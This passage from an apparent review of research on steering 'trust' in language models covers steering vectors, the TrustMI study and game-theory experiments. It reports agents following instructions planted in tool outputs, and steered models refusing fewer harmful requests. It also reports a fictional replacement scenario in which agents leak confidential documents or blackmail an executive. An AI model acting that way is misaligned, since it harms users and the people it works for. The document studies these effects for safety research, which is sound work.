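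Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The difference in answers narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe's main features therefore had some effect on the model, but they were a poor guide to what drove its answers.

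### How steering tests use

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + *α* × vector

where *α* is the strength, and a negative *α* subtracts the vector. Take the trust vector (4, −3) from the network with two activations. A message with activations of (2, 4) had a reading of −0.8, on the distrust side. Adding half the vector gives (4, 2.5), and the reading becomes (16 − 7.5) / 5 = 1.7, on the trust side, although the message is the same. If the assistant now deletes the folder without asking for a file listing, the vector can influence its decision. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a property and then steering it is a stricter test than doing either alone.

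A more exact version compares the steered model's behaviour with its behaviour when the property really is different. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) defines steerability this way for models that control robots. The researcher shifts the activations until a probe's output matches what it would be under a different instruction, such as one naming another object, then compares the robot's actions with those it takes when given that instruction. In the backup case, the researcher would shift the activations until the probe's output matches that for a user with five failed backups, then check whether the assistant asks for as much proof as it asks of such a user.

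Even a perfect match would not show which direction the model uses. If the later layers of the small network ignored the second activation, adding (4, 3) would have the same effect as adding (4, −3). Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show mathematically that when later layers ignore some directions and steering is weak, infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For each of five traits, such as politeness, they also compared vectors found by two methods. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the text hardly differed. This experiment is less convincing than the mathematics, because two vectors would also produce similar text if neither had much effect.

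### Conversations that allow trust or distrust

*TrustMI*, from October 2026, steers an assistant's trust in its user. It starts from Mayer and colleagues' definition and counts the assistant as trusting when it acts on a claim it cannot check, which Lee and See would call reliance. A distrustful assistant still does what the user asked, but without depending on the claim.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each with two possible final replies, from 90 one-line situations, 30 each for ability, benevolence and integrity. In one, which is very close to the backup case, a user says the backup is complete and asks the assistant to run a data migration without a trial run. In another, a user wants to overwrite the shared copy of a project's code and says the other volunteers have already deleted their own copies. The trusting reply gives a command that overwrites the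 shared copy even if someone has added new work, while the distrustful reply gives one that overwrites it only if nobody has. Both replies help the user, and neither mentions trust.

The researchers checked 60 pairs by hand and agreed with the label for the trusting reply 88 per cent of the time. Length did little to distinguish the replies, as trusting ones averaged 165 words and distrustful ones 174.

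Some pairs differ in more than trust, though. When a user says a car manufacturer has emailed a new torque setting for some bolts, the distrustful reply is to accept it only if the updated sheet confirms it, but a careful mechanic might say that to anyone. In another group of conversations, users risk their own savings or job, so caution could express concern for them rather than doubt about them. Vectors trained on these pairs may therefore partly capture general caution.

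### The training objective

The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and trained one steering vector for every layer. Training adjusted the vectors to minimise

*L*(preference) + *γ* × *L*(likelihood) + *λ* × *R*(spread)

The first term comes from a method called Bi-directional Preference Optimization. For one conversation it is

−log *σ*(*dβ* × [log(*T*₁ / *T*₀) − log(*D*₁ / *D*₀)])

*T*₀ is the probability the model gives the trusting reply without steering, and *T*₁ is the probability with steering. *D*₀ and *D*₁ are the same probabilities for the distrustful reply. *σ* is the function that a logistic probe uses to turn a total into a probability. *β* is fixed at 0.5, and *d* is 1 when the vectors are added and −1 when they are subtracted.

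Suppose adding the vectors makes the trusting reply four times as likely and the distrustful one half as likely. The bracket is then log 4 − log 0.5 = log 8, or about 2.08. Half of that is 1.04, and *σ*(1.04) is about 0.74, which gives a loss of 0.30. Vectors with no effect would have a loss of 0.69, so training favours the first set. In a random half of cases, *d* is −1 and the vectors are subtracted. The loss is then lower if subtracting them makes the distrustful reply more likely, so the same vectors have to work in both directions.

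The second term, the likelihood term, penalises steering that makes the trusting reply less likely, which the first term doesn't always do. For example, steering that made the trusting reply half as likely and the distrustful one a sixteenth as likely would also give log 8. The likelihood term is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the trusting reply when the vectors are added. Its weight *γ* was between 0.1 and 0.5 in the runs that used it.

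The third term measures how widely the steering is spread across layers:

*R* = (sum of the vectors' lengths)² / (sum of their squared lengths)

If four layers each have a vector of length 1, *R* is 16 / 4 = 4, and if only one layer has a vector, *R* is 1. The main experiments set *λ* to zero and so ignored this term. In a side experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, a small penalty cut *R* from 28.5 to 12.2 with little loss of effect, so about a dozen layers could produce most of the effect.

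Every conversation comes with a trusting reply and a distrusting one. The vectors are trained to favour the trusting reply whenever they are added, even if the user's story has just changed. The objective doesn't depend on whether the user deserves trust, so training does not push the vectors to reflect the user's record.

### What the vectors changed

The researchers trained vectors for two Qwen models, two Llama models and two OLMo models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, one set acts on the user's last message and another on the reply as the model writes it. On 200 new conversations, a separate language model judged whether steered or unsteered replies showed more trust. Its judgements matched people's on 78 per cent of 60 comparisons. Adding either set of vectors made all six models more trusting, and subtracting it made them less so.

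The researchers then added the user-message vectors to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the user's task is harmless, but someone else has planted instructions in the data that a tool returns. In AgentHarm, the user makes a harmful request or, in a matched version, a harmless one. The AgentHarm scores in the table reflect how much of the task the agent carried out.

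| Model | Planted instructions followed, unsteered | At strength −1 | At strength −2 | Harmful tasks, unsteered and at −2 | Harmless tasks, unsteered and at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 24.6%, 16.3% | 68.6%, 54.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33.6% | 20.8% | 7.1% | 29.5%, 26.9% | 74.8%, 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 45.4%, 41.9% | 48.7%, 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 25.5%, 11.2% | 44.8%, 35.0% |
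| OLMo-3-7B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 8.4%, 1.7% | 30.3%, 7.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 11.4% | 7.3% | 2.2% | 15.9%, 7.1% | 41.7%, 23.9% |

In Qwen3.5-27B, lowering trust at strength −2 cut the rate at which the agent followed planted instructions from 33.6 to 7.1 per cent. A loss of ability doesn't explain this, because the model's average across four tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use fell by only about 1.7 points at that strength. Qwen3.5-9B also improved, but its average fell by 4.7 points at the same strength. At strengths up to 1 in either direction, no model's average moved by more than 2.7 points.

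The results for harmful requests are less impressive. At strength −2, OLMo-3-7B did 80 per cent less of the harmful tasks but also 76 per cent less of the harmless ones, so it had mostly become unhelpful. Raising trust had uneven effects. At strength 2, three of the six models followed planted instructions less often than without steering.

The effect depended heavily on where the researchers added the vectors. When they steered only the user's messages, agents followed planted instructions no less often, and Qwen3.5-9B followed them more often (21.2 per cent, up from 14.3). The researchers suggest that a model that trusts its user less may rely more on its tools. They picked the target themselves by choosing which text to steer, so this apparent success on the target test leaves open whether the model keeps separate levels of trust for the user and the tool.

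A third benchmark puts the agent in a fictional company that is about to replace it. Steering towards more trust made most models more likely to leak confidential documents to an outsider who asked for them. It did not make them more likely to blackmail an executive, which nobody had asked them to do. The researchers conclude that steering mainly affects whether models act on what others ask.

That conclusion fits obedience as well as trust. At strength 2, Llama-3.1-70B refused 6 per cent of AgentHarm's harmful requests, down from 45 per cent. Some of the users openly stated their aims, so believing them would give the model no reason to help.

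### Whether the models normally use these directions

The researchers trained the vectors to change how much an assistant relies on claims, so the vectors' success shows that this behaviour can be controlled from inside the model. It doesn't show how the model normally decides how much to rely on a claim, which may involve a different mechanism.

The vectors came from everyday conversations about user claims, yet they also changed how agents treated the output of tools. This transfer to a new setting is the best evidence that the vectors do more than reproduce phrases from the training replies. They probably act on something that the model uses in several situations. This could be trust, but general caution would also transfer.

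The researchers also translated the conversations into Chinese, Spanish and French and trained new vectors for Qwen3.5-9B. The four sets had cosines between 0.56 and 0.64. They were almost at right angles to the model's average activations for each language, so a direction common to all text does not explain the similarity. The vectors therefore probably don't depend on English wording. But all four sets came from the same conversations, in which the distrustful replies hedge or ask for checks in every language. Without the cosine between two sets trained on different English conversations, a reader can't tell whether 0.6 is high.

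In the three smaller models, the trust vectors were nearly orthogonal to the directions for refusal and sycophancy, with average cosines below 0.02 in absolute value. This is weak evidence that trust is distinct from either, because the trust vectors for the user's message were also nearly orthogonal to those for the reply, with cosines between −0.06 and 0.17, even though both sets came from the same conversations and had similar effects.

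The cosine between the two sets may be low because the model represents its judgement of a user differently from its decision about what to write, or because many vectors can produce the same behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument implies. The researchers also averaged each set across layers before comparing the two, which could hide layers where they are similar.

Comparing the effects on behaviour is a better way to separate trust from refusal and sycophancy. Steering along the refusal direction badly damaged harmless work in Qwen3.5-9B, and steering along the sycophancy direction changed most scores by less than 5 points. Neither reproduced the effect of the trust vectors. But the researchers added those two directions to a single layer and the trust vectors to every layer. Trust steering was also much weaker when limited to one layer. At strength −2, a single-layer trust vector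 reduced Qwen3.5-9B's harmful actions in the fictional company from 21.0 to 14.7 per cent, while the full set reduced them to 1.7 per cent. A fair comparison would steer all three concepts at the same layers, whether one or all.

One earlier result suggests that what can control Qwen3.5-27B's reliance on a source differs from what normally causes it. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu swapped the track records of two sources, the model's choices shifted by 1 percentage point, but it reacted strongly to the trust vectors. The prompts were very different, but steering can evidently change this model's reliance much more than evidence about a source sometimes does.

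### An altruism vector in the trust game

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a vector from the dictator game to try to influence a different task. In the dictator game, one player divides $100 with another who has no say, so a gift cannot be an investment. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it was either a generous or a selfish decision maker, then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that differed consistently between the two prompts across nine wordings.

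They first tested the features by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Under the generous prompt, they replaced the values of the group of features most associated with reasoning tasks with values from the selfish run. The average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random group of the same size. Patching has an advantage over adding a trained vector because the model itself produced the new values, though under another prompt.

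The researchers then combined the features into a steering vector and applied it without telling the model to be generous or selfish. As the trustor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with the vector added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to three short arithmetic puzzles, so it does not simply push numbers up or down.

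The vector came from a contrast that did not involve trust, yet it changed trust-game investments more than twofold. An experimenter who saw only the transfers could have concluded that the model had become more trusting, when it may only have become more generous. This supports the old objection that the amount sent mixes trust with generosity. The result doesn't prove that trust stayed the same, because a model steered towards generosity might also expect more generosity from others. Asking the steered model how much it expects back would help settle this.

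The usual correction for generosity, subtracting what a player gives in a control game, seems to fail for this model. Without steering, it gave away 46.4 per cent in the dictator game but invested only 16.4 per cent in the trust game, so its trust score would be minus 30 percentage points. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues tripled transfers only in the trust game. But tripling gives a generous player more reason to send money, so it cannot easily explain the lower figure.

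### Steering forgiveness and expectations

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived two vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B, one from replies that recommend altruism and one from replies that expect altruism from other people. The second had a larger effect on the model's forecasts of what other players would give, so generosity and expectations are at least partly distinct in the model. This suggests using the expectation vector to improve the trust game. If adding it raised what the model sends in the trust game but not what it gives in the dictator game, that would be much better evidence of trust than a larger transfer alone.

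They also built a vector for forgiveness and used it to steer a model in a trust game against a partner who had previously returned nothing. Another language model rated the steered model's replies as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money. It often sent about $30, which it described as a careful way to rebuild confidence. A test based only on the wording would have got the direction of the change in behaviour wrong. The first test in *TrustMI* has the same weakness because a judge compared written replies, so the changes in what agents did are better evidence than the judge's verdicts.

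Strong steering can also disrupt a model. At high strengths, Sun and Zhang's model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or gave reasons that did not match its decision. Researchers therefore need to check that a steered model still works before they interpret its choices.

### Steering beliefs about another player

Perceived trustworthiness includes an estimate of how someone will behave. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) steered an estimate of this kind in three open models. The models repeatedly played a two-choice game against an opponent that picked each action with a fixed probability. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered this probability more accurately than the models' stated estimates did.

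The researchers then used the probe's weights as a steering vector and compared the steered choices with those the model made against an opponent who actually behaved as the steering suggested. Steering brought the model's choices closer to that comparison in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a poker game, steering gpt-oss-20B towards believing that its opponent held a stronger card did about as well as chance. The estimates had some influence on what the models did, but steering them did not reliably change the models' choices.

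A weak effect can also mean that the researcher picked a poor vector, since the features a probe weights most may not be the ones the model uses. A second result from Sobotka and colleagues avoids this problem. They calculated what each model would have earned by playing the best response to the belief the probe read, and in about 95 per cent of games this was more than the model actually earned. The models therefore did not make full use of the information available to them. When the researchers put the probe's estimates in the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot, but their winnings did not consistently improve.

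Vectors trained to read a belief had weak effects on behaviour, while the vectors in *TrustMI*, which were trained to change behaviour, had strong effects. The tasks and most of the models also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to test the same vector for both how well it reads a belief and how strongly it affects behaviour.

### The experiment still missing

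None of these studies took all three steps: finding a direction without training it on the behaviour, showing that it follows one trustee's record, and then using it to change reliance on that trustee alone. Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotion vectors is a precedent for taking the steps in this order.

For trust, a researcher could start with the messages suggested earlier for checking a trust vector, which vary the number of empty backups. The researcher would look for a direction that tracks that number, without using the assistant's decisions to find it. The direction should then work for new users and new kinds of claim, and pass the same check against unrelated bad news.

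Next, the researcher would put Alice and Bob in the same conversation and use patching. In one run Bob's backups have been sound, and in the other most have failed. The researcher would copy Bob's value along the direction from the first run into the second, at the point where the assistant is about to answer him. If the assistant normally uses this direction, it should now ask Bob for about as little proof as it did in the first run, and treat Alice exactly as before. The size of the change should depend on the stakes, and copying a value of the same size along a random direction should have no effect.

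The researcher should also remove the differences along the direction. If the assistant then treated Bob the same whatever his record, the direction would be necessary for his record to affect the decision, as well as sufficient to change it. If his record still mattered, the model would have another way of using the evidence to make its choice.

If patching Bob's value made the assistant more lenient with Alice, the direction would represent something general, such as caution. If the reading followed Bob's record but patching it did not change the assistant's behaviour, the assistant would represent his failed backups without using that representation in its decisions. The experiment needs a model whose choices depend on records, so the researcher should check this from its answers before looking for a direction.
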